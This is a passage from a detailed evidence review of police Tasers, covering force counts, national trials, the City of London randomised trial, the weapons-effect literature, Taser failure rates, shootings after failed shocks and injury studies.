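Ba and Grogger found only two earlier studies that reported how many force incidents a department had before and after it adopted Tasers, and both were mainly about other outcomes. In the first, Lin and Jones (2010), the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 force incidents in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after. That is a rise of 74 percent, seven times Chicago's estimated first-period increase.

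The other study, *A Multi-Method Evaluation of Police Use of Force Outcomes* (Smith, Kaminski and colleagues, 2010), covers Orlando, Florida, and Austin, Texas. The Orlando data cover 4,222 incidents, from 61 months before officers began using Tasers in February 2003 to 47 months after. The Austin data cover 6,596 incidents over five years, split evenly into before and after. The National Institute of Justice, the US government agency that funded the research, notes that force incidents increased in Orlando and fell in Austin.

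The fall in Austin's force figures is hard to interpret. According to Ba and Grogger, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the city's data counted incidents or the officers involved in them. A count of officers could fall just because each arrest took fewer officers. Austin also phased in its Tasers from 2003 until June 2004, and the study includes those months in the "before" period, so some officers in the "before" figures already had Tasers.

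None of these counts can show that Tasers caused the change. Crime might have risen, drug markets might have become more violent, or the department might have hired more officers or tightened its reporting rules. The department may also have bought Tasers in response to growing violence, in which case force would have risen anyway. The researchers made no causal claim about the number of incidents, and their figures are best read as a reason to investigate further.

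Chicago shows how misleading such counts can be. Among patrol officers alone, force rose 20 percent in the first period, about twice the estimate that takes the sergeants' trend into account. In the last period it rose less than 2 percent, while Ba and Grogger estimate a substantial fall. The estimates therefore depend as much on the comparison group as on the raw counts, so doubts about whether sergeants were a good comparison group matter too.

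The dataset that Alpert, Smith and Fridell archived includes monthly counts of force incidents and Taser uses in the two other cities, Orlando and Austin. Researchers may still be able to get better evidence by comparing these with counts from cities that adopted Tasers later, if those cities recorded force in the same way.

### National trials and roll-outs

The most direct European evidence on total force comes from Norway, where police, who normally don't carry guns, tried Tasers in four districts in 2019 and 2020. Hansson, Inzunza and Stjerna Doohan (2021), in *The Norwegian police's use of conducted energy weapons*, surveyed officers with and without Tasers before the trial, during it and towards its end. They conclude that Tasers didn't seem to affect total force but could reduce the use of other tools, especially pepper spray. In interviews, officers said they had been able to resolve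 the same situations before they had Tasers, but could now do so with less intrusive force.

This is what one would expect if Tasers mostly replaced other force and led to few new uses. Norway's rules also support this explanation. They allowed officers to use the weapon only against threats to life or of serious injury, and only when milder means had failed or seemed inadequate. An officer could not lawfully use a Taser just to hurry someone who was arguing.

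But the finding relies on officers' survey answers for every kind of force except Taser use, which Norway's police recorded during the trial. Between 55 and 68 percent of officers responded to each survey, and the researchers could track only 191 officers through all three. Some officers with Tasers also worked in the same area as officers in the control group. In the first survey, the Stavanger area had 66 officers in one group and 56 in the other. Control officers there could presumably call on a colleague with a Taser, much as Chicago's patrol officers could once call on a sergeant. The study could easily have missed a 10 percent change in total force, the size of Chicago's initial rise.

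Norway extended Tasers to patrol officers nationwide in September 2021, according to News in English's *All police get electric shock weapons* (2021). The Police Directorate had concluded that Tasers could lower the risk of serious injury and the use of deadly force. Hansson and colleagues found support for that view in interviews, but their surveys showed no significant difference in injuries between officers with and without Tasers.

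Most evaluations elsewhere have not measured total force. In a Swedish trial that began in 2018, officers felt that Tasers reduced the risk of violence, and the researchers thought the weapon might reduce the use of pepper spray, batons and, to some degree, guns. Hansson and colleagues report that this trial, too, reached no firm conclusion about injuries. When Police Scotland extended Tasers to officers outside its firearms units, the first aim of the *Evaluation of Extended Use and Deployment of Conductive Energy Devices Tasers* (2021) was to compare the views of officers, stakeholders and community representatives before and after the change. These views matter for public trust, but they can't show whether force rose.

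New Zealand has a longer record, but it covers only Taser use. Its police introduced Tasers in 2009 after a trial. *An analysis of the effectiveness and use by the New Zealand Police* found that Taser use rose every year from 2010 to 2017, that officers fired the device more often relative to only showing it, and that injuries to both officers and subjects increased. This looks like usage creep, the gradual spread of a weapon to less serious situations than those it was adopted for. But the study had no comparison group, and it describes Taser use at violent events. More such events, or more officers with Tasers, could have produced the same pattern.

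A fall in Taser incidents is also hard to interpret. NL Times reported 76 incidents involving Tasers during a Dutch trial, 30 percent fewer than in the same period a year earlier. In 62 percent of them, officers only had to threaten to use the weapon. Those officers may have avoided a fight, or they may have threatened people they could have persuaded without a weapon. Determining which happened would require information about comparable encounters without Tasers.

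England and Wales record almost all force, but their national total varies too much to show the effect of Tasers. *The compounding effect* cites 659,372 force incidents and 33,351 Taser uses in the year to March 2023, and describes a steady rise over two decades in the number of officers authorised to carry the device. Two years later, the Home Office counted 812,449 force reports, of which 33,421 involved Tasers. Recorded force had risen by 23 percent, while Taser use had hardly changed. The increase of about 153,000 reports is more than four times the annual number of Taser uses, so changes in recording and ordinary police work could hide even a large effect of Tasers on other force.

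## Whether a visible Taser provokes resistance

Comparing force before and after a Taser roll-out can't separate the weapon's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. A randomised trial can, in principle, and the City of London Police, a small force covering London's financial district, took part in one. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, randomly chose which shifts would include officers with Tasers. Crime, weather and days of the week should therefore have been similar across the two sets of shifts, so the trial didn't need a substitute comparison group such as Chicago's sergeants.

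The trial ran from June 2016 to June 2017, according to the University of Cambridge, Ariel's university at the time. It compared 400 shifts with a Taser carrier to 400 without one, and officers dealt with 5,981 incidents.

| Outcome | Taser shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|
| Force by officers carrying a Taser | 48% higher |
| Force by their colleagues without one | 19% higher |
| Force by all officers | 23% higher |
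| Assaults on officers | 6 against 3 |
| Complaints | 5 against 9 |

Officers drew a Taser nine times during the trial and fired it twice. Firing can't explain the rise in force, especially among colleagues who didn't carry a Taser. The extra force must have come largely from other tactics. The trial's definition of force included handcuffing, restraint and CS spray, an irritant. In Chicago, by contrast, Taser use rose sharply and most other kinds of force seemed to fall.

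Ariel's lecture slides, *What Police Wear and Why It Matters* (2019), describe the trial differently, as 678 shifts over six months. They also give assault rates of 0.4 and 0.2 per 1,000 incidents, about a fifth of the rates implied by six and three assaults in some 6,000 incidents. Both accounts report results in the same direction, but the discrepancies make it hard to know how much data each percentage is based on.

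### The researchers' explanation

Ariel and colleagues attribute the extra force to the weapons effect, the hypothesis that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, a suspect sees the Taser, feels threatened and becomes more hostile, and the officer responds with more force. Ariel acknowledges that the trial didn't observe how anyone made decisions. But complaints and injuries to suspects didn't increase, and he takes this as a sign that the police didn't start the hostility.

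That is weak support. The slides record no injured suspects, so the injury data could hardly have shown rougher policing. There were also only 14 complaints, and if Tasers made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to nine would still occur about 42 percent of the time.

The assaults matter more because they are the main evidence that suspects behaved differently, but there were only nine. If each was equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The researchers consider the doubling significant. Benjamin (2020), in *Less than lethal weapons effect*, accepts that it is statistically significant but doubts that it matters much in practice. Benjamin, a social psychologist who studies the weapons effect, estimated the effect at 0.18 standard deviations, which he calls fairly small. He still welcomed the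 trial for testing the idea outside the laboratory.

### The 1967 experiment

The hypothesis goes back to Berkowitz and LePage (1967), in *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*. They told 100 male students at the University of Wisconsin that they were taking part in a study of stress. Each student wrote down ideas for promoting a singer, and a partner secretly working for the experimenters rated the ideas with electric shocks, from one for very good to ten for very bad. Students who received seven shocks became angrier than those who received one.

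Each student then used shocks to rate the partner's work. The experimenters placed a shotgun and a revolver, two badminton racquets, or nothing near the shock key. They told some students that the guns belonged to the partner and others that the guns belonged to someone else. The table gives the average number of shocks the students delivered.

| On the table | Students who had received one shock | Students who had received seven |
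|---|---|---|
| Partner's guns | 2.60 | 6.07 |
| Someone else's guns | 2.20 | 5.67 |
| Nothing | 3.07 | 4.67 |
| Badminton racquets | Not tested | 4.60 |

The guns added a little over one shock among the angry students and none among the others. Even for the angry students, the difference between someone else's guns and an empty table wasn't statistically significant, and the guns didn't reliably change how long these students held down the key.

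The students may have guessed what the guns were for and played along. Berkowitz and LePage argued against this, saying that no student voiced suspicion about the guns and that, if students were playing along, the calmer ones should have done so too. But they had excluded 39 other students, 21 of them for suspecting the partner.

The partner's guns are the closest parallel to a police officer's Taser, but the students had nothing to fear from them. The experimenter had said there would be no more shocks after that round, so the partner couldn't retaliate. A suspect who shoves an officer, however, risks being shocked with the Taser he sees.

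Berkowitz and LePage also applied their finding to the person holding the gun, suggesting that the weapon might make him more aggressive. By that logic, a Taser could make the officer more aggressive as well as the suspect. The London results would fit an effect on officers at least as well as one on suspects, since force rose most among the officers who carried Tasers.

### Later tests

Ariel says that researchers have replicated the 1967 experiment 78 times. That is also the number of studies in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research) led by Benjamin. Many attempts to find an effect on behaviour failed. Retraction Watch's *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author’s weapons paper is flagged* (2017) reports that the psychologist Joseph Hilgard found a calculation error in the first version of the meta-analysis, the journal published an expression of concern,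 and Benjamin urged more caution about effects on behaviour. The corrected version still found that weapons increased aggression on average across all aggression-related outcomes. But some of its averages didn't hold up once the researchers allowed for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published.

An earlier meta-analysis, by Carlson and colleagues in 1990, found an average effect near zero in studies that tested weapons alone. A blog post, *The weapons priming effect pt 2* (2016), recalculated the figure as 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.32. Carlson and colleagues thought that weapons made unsuspecting people more aggressive but made people who knew they were being judged more restrained, so the two effects cancelled out. The post's recalculation did not reproduce that pattern from the published tables. If the pattern is real, it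 counts against the London explanation, because people dealing with a police officer usually know that the officer is judging them.

The results may also depend on who ran the study. Benjamin (2018), in *Research Confidential*, looked at experiments that provoked participants and then measured their aggressive behaviour. Researchers connected with Berkowitz found an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations, while independent researchers found 0.19, not distinguishable from zero. He calls the analysis preliminary, and the margins of error overlap so much that the gap could be due to chance.

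*The interaction of mere exposure to weapons and provocation* (Benjamin, 2021) examined the original claim that weapons matter most when people are angry. Of the 11 relevant studies Benjamin found, five didn't report the necessary result and three found no significant effect. The remaining three were too few to show whether the effect was real.

Effects on thoughts have held up better than effects on behaviour. In Benjamin's comparison, independent researchers found about the same effect on thoughts as those who had promoted the idea. The two experiments in PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019) are relevant to police because guns prompted such thoughts even when a "good guy" held them. But neither experiment measured behaviour, and a suspect who has aggressive thoughts may still comply.

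Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. *The weapons priming effect* (2016), from the same blog, describes a 1975 study in which a pickup truck stayed still for 12 seconds after the light turned green while researchers waited to see whether the driver behind would honk. Some trucks had a rifle in the rear window and a bumper sticker reading "Vengeance". In the first experiment, with 92 drivers, this combination led to more honking only when a curtain hid the truck's driver. In the second, with 200, it led men in newer cars to honk more and men in older cars to honk less, and had no effect on women. This is weak evidence, because splitting a sample into enough groups will usually produce a significant result in at least one of them.

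Researchers disagree about whether seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. A book chapter, *The Weapons Effect*, concludes that it does, whether or not they have been provoked, and even if the weapon is a toy. Benjamin (2019) calls the evidence on aggressive behaviour "inconclusive at best". Benjamin's assessment seems to fit the evidence better, so the earlier research can't make up for the London trial having recorded only nine assaults.

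### Bolder officers, fuller records and riskier calls

The rise in force could be real even if suspects behaved no differently. Officers carrying a Taser may enter more confrontations and then use their hands or handcuffs without touching the Taser.

The officers who carried Tasers may simply have been bolder to begin with. According to Ariel's slides, the police force trained 84 officers and certified 58 of them to carry Tasers. It assigned the certified officers to the Taser shifts and only occasionally to the others, which they worked without the weapon. The two sets of shifts therefore differed in who was working as well as in what they carried, although Ariel told the university that the presence of a Taser was the only difference. If the certified officers were keener on confrontation than the rest, the use of force would rise on their shifts even without Tasers. Choosing shifts at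 random doesn't remove this problem; the police force would have had to choose at random whether the same officers carried Tasers on a given shift.

This seems to be the trial's most serious weakness, and the existing records might help resolve it. Researchers could compare the certified officers' use of force on shifts with a Taser and on the few shifts they worked without one.

The way officers recorded force could also have caused the difference between the two sets of shifts. Officers fresh from Taser training might fill in force forms more carefully, especially for minor acts such as handcuffing someone who cooperates. A general improvement in record-keeping couldn't produce the difference, because it would affect both sets of shifts equally. According to the slides, the outcome records were independent of the experiment, which guards against researchers shaping the data. But officers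 would normally still report their own force, and they knew whether they had a Taser.

The Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, raises a different objection in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. It argues that officers with Tasers go to more dangerous calls because they have them, so they use more force and face more assaults.

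Suppose officers on a shift handle 100 calls and use force in 10 of them. Taser carriers take 40 of the calls and their colleagues take 60. If the control room assigns calls at random, carriers will use force about four times and colleagues about six. If it sends more of the dangerous calls to carriers, carriers might use force six times and colleagues four. The carriers' rate would then be 50 percent higher, almost exactly the increase in the trial, without anyone behaving differently. The colleagues' rate would be a third lower, and the shift's total would still be 10.

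In London, the rate of force rose by 19 percent among the carriers' colleagues and by 23 percent overall. Sorting calls within a shift can explain why carriers used more force than their colleagues, but it can't by itself explain why officers as a whole used more force than on shifts without Tasers. For sorting to explain that, Taser shifts would have had to take on dangerous work from other shifts or units. For example, the police might have saved planned arrests for Taser shifts, or frontline carriers might have taken calls that went to specialist units on other days.

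The rise among colleagues is also less independent of the rise among carriers than it looks. Two officers who restrain the same man may both report force, so a carrier who gets into more struggles can raise the figure for the officer beside her. Colleagues may also account for most of the increase. If the overall 23 percent is a weighted average of the other two figures, carriers handled only about 14 percent of the incidents, and officers without Tasers contributed roughly 70 percent of the extra force. The weapons effect would then have to work mainly through a Taser carried by another officer. The 14 percent share is also hard to reconcile with the slides, which put carriers at about 40 percent of the officers on a Taser shift.

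### An unusual force and a small sample

The City of London Police is a poor model for most forces. The Federation notes that it has fewer than 700 officers, only a small share of them on the front line, while other forces deal with several thousand incidents a day. The City force also leads nationally on economic crime. The results of a trial there can be correct for the City, but drunk people on a Saturday night in a large northern town may react differently to a Taser.

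A larger trial would mainly help clarify the effect on assaults. Researchers would need about 70 assaults in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level. At London's rate of nine in 800 shifts, that would take more than 6,000 shifts, though a busier force could need fewer. Chief Superintendent David Lawes, the co-author from the City police, said when the results came out that several other forces were interested in repeating the study outside London.

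For now, the overall rise in force deserves more weight than the proposed explanation for it. The rise is based on more events than the assault figures, and the sorting of calls doesn't explain it. But it conflicts with Norway's surveys, which found no apparent change in total force, and the trial doesn't rule out that the officers who carried Tasers differed from those who didn't.

### Hiding the Taser

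Ariel and colleagues propose better training and keeping Tasers out of sight. Ariel argues that concealment would be cheap, shouldn't make the weapon less effective, and might work for police firearms too. Lawes said the City police were considering a different holster or wearing the Taser elsewhere on the body, and had added the findings to their Taser training.

The Federation wants a much larger and more representative study first. It regards the Taser as a visible deterrent and says the public finds it reassuring. In a poll it cites, four in five people said they would be as likely or more likely to approach an officer for help if the officer carried a Taser. The poll is relevant to public confidence, but it is weak evidence of how people react to a visible Taser when an officer is trying to arrest them.

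Whether hiding a Taser works depends on whether the Taser changes the behaviour of the officer or of the people who see it, since the officer knows she is carrying it either way. A trial could separate the two effects by randomly assigning the same certified officers to work with no Taser, a hidden Taser or a visible one.

| If this is the cause | Expected pattern of force |
|---|---|
| The sight of a Taser provokes people | Higher only with a visible Taser |
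| Carrying a Taser makes officers bolder | Higher with a hidden or a visible Taser |
| Certified officers were bolder already | The same in all three groups |
| The sight of a Taser deters people | Lower only with a visible Taser |

Several of these could operate at once. People would eventually learn that officers carried hidden Tasers, and they might then assume that every officer had one.

Oliver Feeley-Sprague, Amnesty UK's policing director, said the London results reinforced the organisation's concerns about Tasers becoming normal in day-to-day policing (Doherty, 2018, *Police officers armed with Tasers more likely to be attacked*). Amnesty accepts Tasers for life-threatening situations but wants only highly trained specialists to have them. That policy would reduce the number of people who see a Taser, whatever caused the extra force.

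### Aiming without firing

The Federation also claims that officers resolve 85 percent of Taser incidents by "red dotting" the person, without firing. This could be consistent with the London trial, because a Taser might provoke people while it sits in a holster and still make them give up when an officer points it at their chest. The trial provides almost no evidence on this point because officers drew their Tasers only nine times, seven of them without shocking anyone.

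The official figure for England and Wales is now even higher, at 92 percent, but it doesn't show whether aiming the Taser ended the encounter. To find out how often aiming works, researchers would need to know the order of events. Body-worn video could show how much the person was resisting before the red dot appeared, whether the resistance stopped within a few seconds, and what other force the officer used.

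They would also need to know how many people would have complied without a Taser. Suppose officers aim Tasers at 100 people and 85 give up. If 70 of those 85 would have given up anyway, the Taser spared 15 people from other force and threatened 70 unnecessarily. If only 20 would have given up anyway, it spared 65 and threatened 20 unnecessarily.

Shifts randomly assigned to have Tasers or not could supply that comparison, because chance would decide whether the responding officer had one. Researchers could take video of all encounters on both kinds of shift, including those without force, match the encounters by how the person behaved before any weapon was drawn, and compare how the encounters ended.

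## Whether Tasers replace gunfire

Several large US police departments have bought more Tasers because they believe Tasers reduce police shootings, according to Ba and Grogger. *Technological innovation and police officers' understanding and use of force*, a study of three urban US departments, describes officers who also see the Taser as a way to avoid firing their guns. If Tasers do prevent shootings, a department might reasonably accept many extra Taser uses for each shooting it avoids.

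### What has to go right

A Taser can replace a gun only if it stops the person before he hurts anyone, and that depends partly on distance. *Tasers are less reliable than their maker has claimed* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019), an investigation for the US news organisation APM Reports, explains that both darts have to hit and should land at least a foot apart, or the current may not lock enough muscle. The darts spread as they fly, so an officer can be too close as well as too far away.

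| Taser design | Angle between the darts | Distance at which they are a foot apart |
|---|---|---|
| Early Tasers (1974) | 12 degrees | About 4 feet |
| M26, X26 and X26P | 8 degrees | 7 feet |
| X2 | 7 degrees | About 9 feet |
| Taser 7 (2018) | 12 degrees | About 4 feet |

In New York and Fort Worth, officers fired their Tasers from 7 feet or less about 75 percent of the time. At that range, the darts from an X2 Taser would not have spread a foot apart.

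The officer also needs time to fire, see whether the shock works and, if it doesn't, switch to a gun. She can't safely do this alone. The Sacramento Police Department's *Less Lethal Force Update* (2002) barred officers from holding a Taser and a firearm at once, and warned that the Taser was not a substitute for deadly force. In practice, one officer has to aim the Taser while a colleague stands ready with a gun.

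*Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons* (Williams, Reinhard and Oriola, 2022) identifies 14 cases since 2004 in which suspects shot and killed a total of 16 officers after a Taser failed. Tasers are therefore a poor response to someone with a gun. They are probably best able to replace gunfire when a person with a knife or a bat is several feet away and facing at least two officers.

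### The Las Vegas experiment

Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010), in *The impact of TASERs on police use-of-force decisions*, tested whether carrying a Taser changes officers' decisions about force. They randomly assigned Las Vegas officers to carry a Taser or only their usual weapons, with 32 officers in each group, and ran them through training scenarios with different levels of resistance. In the most dangerous scenario, where the suspect's weapon was a cinder block, 17 officers without Tasers fired their guns, compared with 7 officers with Tasers.

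That is a fall from 53 to 22 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few officers, the true difference could be from about 9 to 54 percentage points. Officers with Tasers also used pepper spray and batons less against aggressive physical resistance, and they treated passive resisters no differently than the other group did. Tasers therefore mostly replaced equal or greater force in training.

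The researchers chose a cinder block rather than a gun because it let officers consider a wider range of responses. That suited a study of how officers choose between weapons, but it means the result applies to the kind of threat for which a Taser is most useful. The scenarios also included backup, which department policy requires on such calls, though Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that many real situations escalate before backup arrives.

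The Tasers held simulation cartridges, so the experiment measured which weapon officers chose but not how often a real shock would have stopped the attacker. Ten fewer officers fired their guns when they had Tasers. If real Tasers had failed three times in ten, about three of those ten officers might still have had to shoot, with less time to do it.

The lack of real danger could have affected the result in either direction. Officers who couldn't be killed may have been more willing to try a Taser first, but they may also have been more willing to shoot because they couldn't kill anyone. Both groups trained under the same conditions, so the artificial setting doesn't by itself explain the gap between them. The officers said the scenario felt real, but a training exercise can't establish whether a frightened officer would be as likely to choose the Taser.

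A later encounter in the same city resembled the scenario but ended differently. In September 2024, a man with a metal bat charged at officers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas police have option to use ‘less-lethal’ force*. Officers used a Taser on him, but it had no effect. As they tried again, another officer fired two rounds and killed him. A second officer with a gun makes it safer to try a Taser, but that officer is also ready to shoot as soon as the Taser fails.

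### Evidence from real police work

In *Comparing safety outcomes in police use-of-force cases* (2009), Taylor, Woods and colleagues compared seven US agencies that adopted Tasers with six that did not. They matched the groups on violent crime, police activity, agency size and population, and sought about two years of records from before and after the change. Ba and Grogger report that the study found no significant effect on firearm use, but estimate that it included only about 100 firearm incidents.

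The study has even less data on suspects killed by officers. Taylor and colleagues had 44 such deaths and warn that this gave them little statistical power. Their percentages imply that only about six occurred before the change. In the agencies that adopted Tasers, the share of force cases in which an officer killed a suspect rose from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few deaths.

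In *The influence of agency policies on conducted energy device use*, Ferdik, Sevigny and colleagues (2014) compared Taser policies across a nationally representative sample of US agencies. Agencies with less restrictive policies used Tasers more and had fewer fatal shootings. We would expect this pattern if officers used Tasers in place of guns, and it is the most favourable field evidence for such replacement among these studies.

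But the policies may not have caused the difference. An agency might tighten its Taser rules after a series of controversial deaths, including shootings, in which case a high number of shootings would have led to the strict policy. Agencies with permissive Taser rules could also differ in training, leadership or the kinds of calls they answer. Ferdik and colleagues say that their design can't support causal claims, yet they suggest that departments consider more liberal policies. That suggestion goes beyond their evidence, especially since the same policies were also associated with more Taser use. A police chief would need to know how many extra shocks a more liberal policy would cause for each shooting it prevented, which can't be determined from a correlation.

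### Why a real reduction could go unnoticed

Shootings are rare enough that a study can easily miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose officers carry Tasers for half of the police work in a study, and nothing else differs between the halves. The table shows roughly how many shootings the study would need, across both halves, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction at the usual 5 percent significance level.

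| True reduction in shootings | Shootings needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 70 |
| 20 percent | 640 |
| 10 percent | 2,800 |

With 100 shootings, even this ideal study could reliably detect only a fall of about 44 percent or more. Taylor and colleagues needed more data than that because they compared changes over time between two sets of agencies, and each extra comparison adds uncertainty. Lin and Jones's study of the Washington State Patrol recorded just 13 uses of firearms in three years. Even Chicago's much larger sample couldn't rule out a moderate reduction.

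Police in the United States shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, so a 10 percent fall would save about 100 lives. None of these studies could have reliably detected a fall that small. Their null results are good evidence that Tasers don't eliminate shootings, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

### How often Tasers fail

Axon, which makes the Taser, has claimed over the years that the weapon subdues people 80 to 97 percent of the time in the field. Gilbert and colleagues obtained usable records from 12 of the 20 largest US cities, covering more than 30,000 uses. Officers rated 54.7 percent of uses successful in Indianapolis, 57.1 percent in Los Angeles, 77.4 percent in New York and 79.5 percent in El Paso, the highest of the 12. The rate was below 70 percent in seven cities. Williams and colleagues conclude from research and field data that Tasers were ineffective in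 as many as 47 percent of uses.

The Los Angeles and New York figures aren't directly comparable. If an officer shocks someone three times and only the third shock works, Los Angeles counts one success in three, while New York counts one success in one. The Los Angeles method is more informative for an officer facing a knife, because she may not get a second attempt.

Axon objects that police data may leave out people who gave up at the sight of the Taser. The objection is fair when judging the Taser's overall usefulness, but it matters less for gunfire, because once someone has ignored the threat of a shock and started to attack, his life may depend on whether it works.

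Some newer models seem to have been less reliable than the one they replaced. From 2009, Axon introduced Tasers with roughly half the electrical charge of the popular X26, saying that this improved the safety margin. In New York, Los Angeles and Houston, officers rated these models, the X2 and X26P, as effective 6 to 7 percentage points less often. *How we did it* (Hing, 2019) reports that other recorded factors, such as the officer's rank, did not fully explain the difference, though Hing acknowledges that unrecorded factors might. Axon's medical director found the old and new models equally effective, but the only publicly available study behind that claim tested four volunteers.

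Those ratings can't be carried over to current models. The Taser 7 returned to a wide dart angle to work at close range, which addresses a known cause of failure. The ten-shot model gives an officer more chances to correct a miss, but each attempt takes time she may not have. With either change, a heavy coat can still keep a dart from reaching the skin.

### Shootings after a failed shock

In *Tased, then shot*, Caputo, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) reviewed nearly 3,000 US police shootings from 2015 to 2017 and found that in 258 of them, about 9 percent, police killed someone after a Taser failed to subdue the person. In Los Angeles, which had ordered almost every patrol officer to carry a Taser, this happened in at least 5 of 21 fatal police shootings in 2015. Williams and colleagues counted 1,349 such deaths across the country from 1985 to 2020.

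These figures don't show that Tasers cause shootings. In many of these cases, the officer might have fired her gun immediately if she had carried no Taser, and the failed shock was an attempt to avoid shooting. In 106 of the 258 cases, the person became more violent after the shock. Pain may have provoked some of them, but others were probably already becoming more violent, which could be why the officer used the Taser.

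The death of Phil Grenon is harder to explain as a failed attempt to avoid gunfire. Grenon, who was 76 and mentally ill, met police at his door in Burlington, Vermont, in March 2016 with a knife in each hand. An officer's first Taser shot had no effect, and Grenon shut himself alone in his apartment. He did not answer police calls, and almost four hours later officers went in and found him standing silently in the shower. They planned to stun him, pin him with a shield and handcuff him.

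An officer fired a Taser X2 from about 3 or 4 feet, less than half the distance that model needs. Grenon screamed, pulled out the darts and came at the officers with his knives. Another Taser also failed, and an officer shot him dead. The police chief, Brandon del Pozo, later said he wouldn't make the same plan again.

Without a Taser, the police would probably have waited longer or found another way to keep Grenon at a distance. The department later bought an eight-foot pole for pinning someone to a wall. The police forced a confrontation partly because they expected the Taser to work, and the confrontation ended in gunfire. A study that looked only at the moment of the shooting would count this as a case in which an officer tried milder force first.

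### Counting the lives saved

Fatal shootings that follow failed Taser shocks can also help to estimate how many shootings Tasers prevent. Suppose that officers use Tasers in encounters with some risk of a fatal shooting, and that a failed shock leaves that risk as high as it would have been without a Taser. If Tasers work 80 percent of the time, there are four successes for every failure, so each fatal shooting after a failed shock implies that about four were prevented. If Tasers work 55 percent of the time, each implies that only about 1.2 were prevented.

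Applying the success rates in Indianapolis and El Paso to the 258 deaths gives an estimate of about 310 to 1,000 lives saved over three years. Tasers would then have cut fatal police shootings by 9 to 25 percent, about the size of effect that the field studies were too small to detect. The estimate is probably too high, because a failed shock may make someone more dangerous and Tasers may fail more often against people violent enough to be shot. Officers without Tasers might also have waited instead of moving in, as they could have done with Grenon. But the journalists may have missed some deaths, which would make the estimate too low.

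Axon's own figure is far higher. Williams and colleagues report that by November 2020 the company claimed Tasers had saved more than 245,000 lives in about 4.5 million field uses. That averages about 9,000 lives a year over the 27 years since the company's founding, or nine times the number of people US police now shoot dead annually. Some uses were presumably in other countries, but police in many of those countries rarely shoot anyone, so most of the deaths supposedly prevented would have had to be in the United States.

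Axon's claim amounts to one life saved in every 18 uses, or 5.4 percent. *Conductive electrical devices*, a medical study of police Taser use, classifies 23 deployments, also 5.4 percent of its total, as cases in which the Taser clearly prevented police from using lethal force, which is slightly different from saving a life. The match may be a coincidence, but multiplying the study's percentage by 4.5 million uses gives 243,000, almost exactly Axon's total.

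If Axon calculated its figure this way, it assumed that 23 judgements about what officers would otherwise have done were correct, and that the same share applies to every department, including those whose officers use Tasers on people who pull an arm away. It also assumed that every use of lethal force would have killed someone. In Chicago, only 58.1 percent of firearm incidents injured the suspect, and Ba and Grogger suspect that in many of the others the officer missed. At that rate, 245,000 avoided shootings would mean only 142,000 lives saved, even if every injury were fatal.

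Chicago's data also provide a direct check on the 5.4 percent figure. If that share of patrol officers' additional Taser incidents had replaced gunfire, their firearm incidents should have fallen by more than half. If sergeants are a fair comparison group, the estimates for the first two and a half years rule out a fall that large, but the estimates for the later period don't.

Even a correct count of prevented shootings would overstate the lives Tasers save if having a Taser also led officers into confrontations that ended in fatal gunfire. Axon's count of lives saved does not subtract such deaths.

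## Whether Tasers reduce injuries and deaths

Researchers have much more data on injuries than on shootings because injuries are far more common. Smith and colleagues, who also produced the Orlando and Austin figures, pooled about 25,000 force records from 12 US police agencies. Suspects were injured in about 39 percent of the incidents and officers in 14 percent. Most injuries were probably minor. Of 414 injured suspects in Miami-Dade County, 18 percent had a major injury, such as a broken bone, a dog bite or a gunshot wound. Even studies with thousands of cases have produced conflicting results on whether Tasers protect suspects, officers, both or neither.

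### Incidents with and without a Taser

*The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) gives results for the 12 agencies, which Smith and colleagues' report covers in more detail. Suspects' odds of injury were 66 percent lower when officers used a Taser, after adjusting for the suspect's sex and race and for any use of pepper spray or hands-on force. Odds are the number of injured people divided by the number of uninjured, so the injury rate falls by less. A 66 percent cut in the odds would lower an injury rate of 43 percent to about 20 percent. When the researchers also adjusted for resistance, the odds were 51 to 59 percent lower.

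The findings for officers are less clear. MacDonald and colleagues write in their abstract that officers' odds of injury also fell, but the tables in the longer report show no effect. That report's raw figures imply that officers were injured in about 8 percent of Taser incidents and 16 percent of the others. The difference disappears after adjustment, probably in large part because the model accounts for hands-on force, which roughly quadrupled officers' odds of injury.

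That adjustment may hide the Taser's main benefit. If an officer fires a Taser and so never has to wrestle the suspect, the Taser's estimated effect excludes any injury she avoided by not wrestling. The null result therefore means only that a Taser doesn't make officers safer in incidents with the same amount of hands-on force.

The model includes only hands-on force, pepper spray and Tasers, so an incident with none of these must have involved something else, such as a baton, a dog or a gun. Some of the Taser's apparent safety for suspects could therefore come from comparing it with dogs, which raised suspects' odds of injury almost fortyfold in Richland County, South Carolina, according to the National Institute of Justice.

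Smith and colleagues also analysed three of the agencies separately. Tasers were associated with fewer injuries to both suspects and officers in Miami-Dade and to suspects only in Seattle, but not with fewer injuries to either group in Richland County. Miami-Dade's officers had no pepper spray, while Richland's deputies had long relied on it, and it cut their suspects' odds of injury by almost 70 percent. The researchers suggest that Tasers may have made less difference in Richland because pepper spray had already reduced injuries. Three agencies are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the evidence from elsewhere.

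### Why another team found more injuries

Terrill and Paoline (2012) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about suspects. They studied almost 14,000 force incidents at seven agencies, more than 2,600 of which involved a Taser (Medical Xpress, 2012). *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 field studies, gives the risk ratios for Terrill and Paoline's study. A suspect's risk of injury from a Taser was 1.65 times the risk from physical force and 3.04 times the risk from pepper spray, but only 0.4 times the risk from a group of weapons that included batons, beanbag rounds, dogs and firearms.

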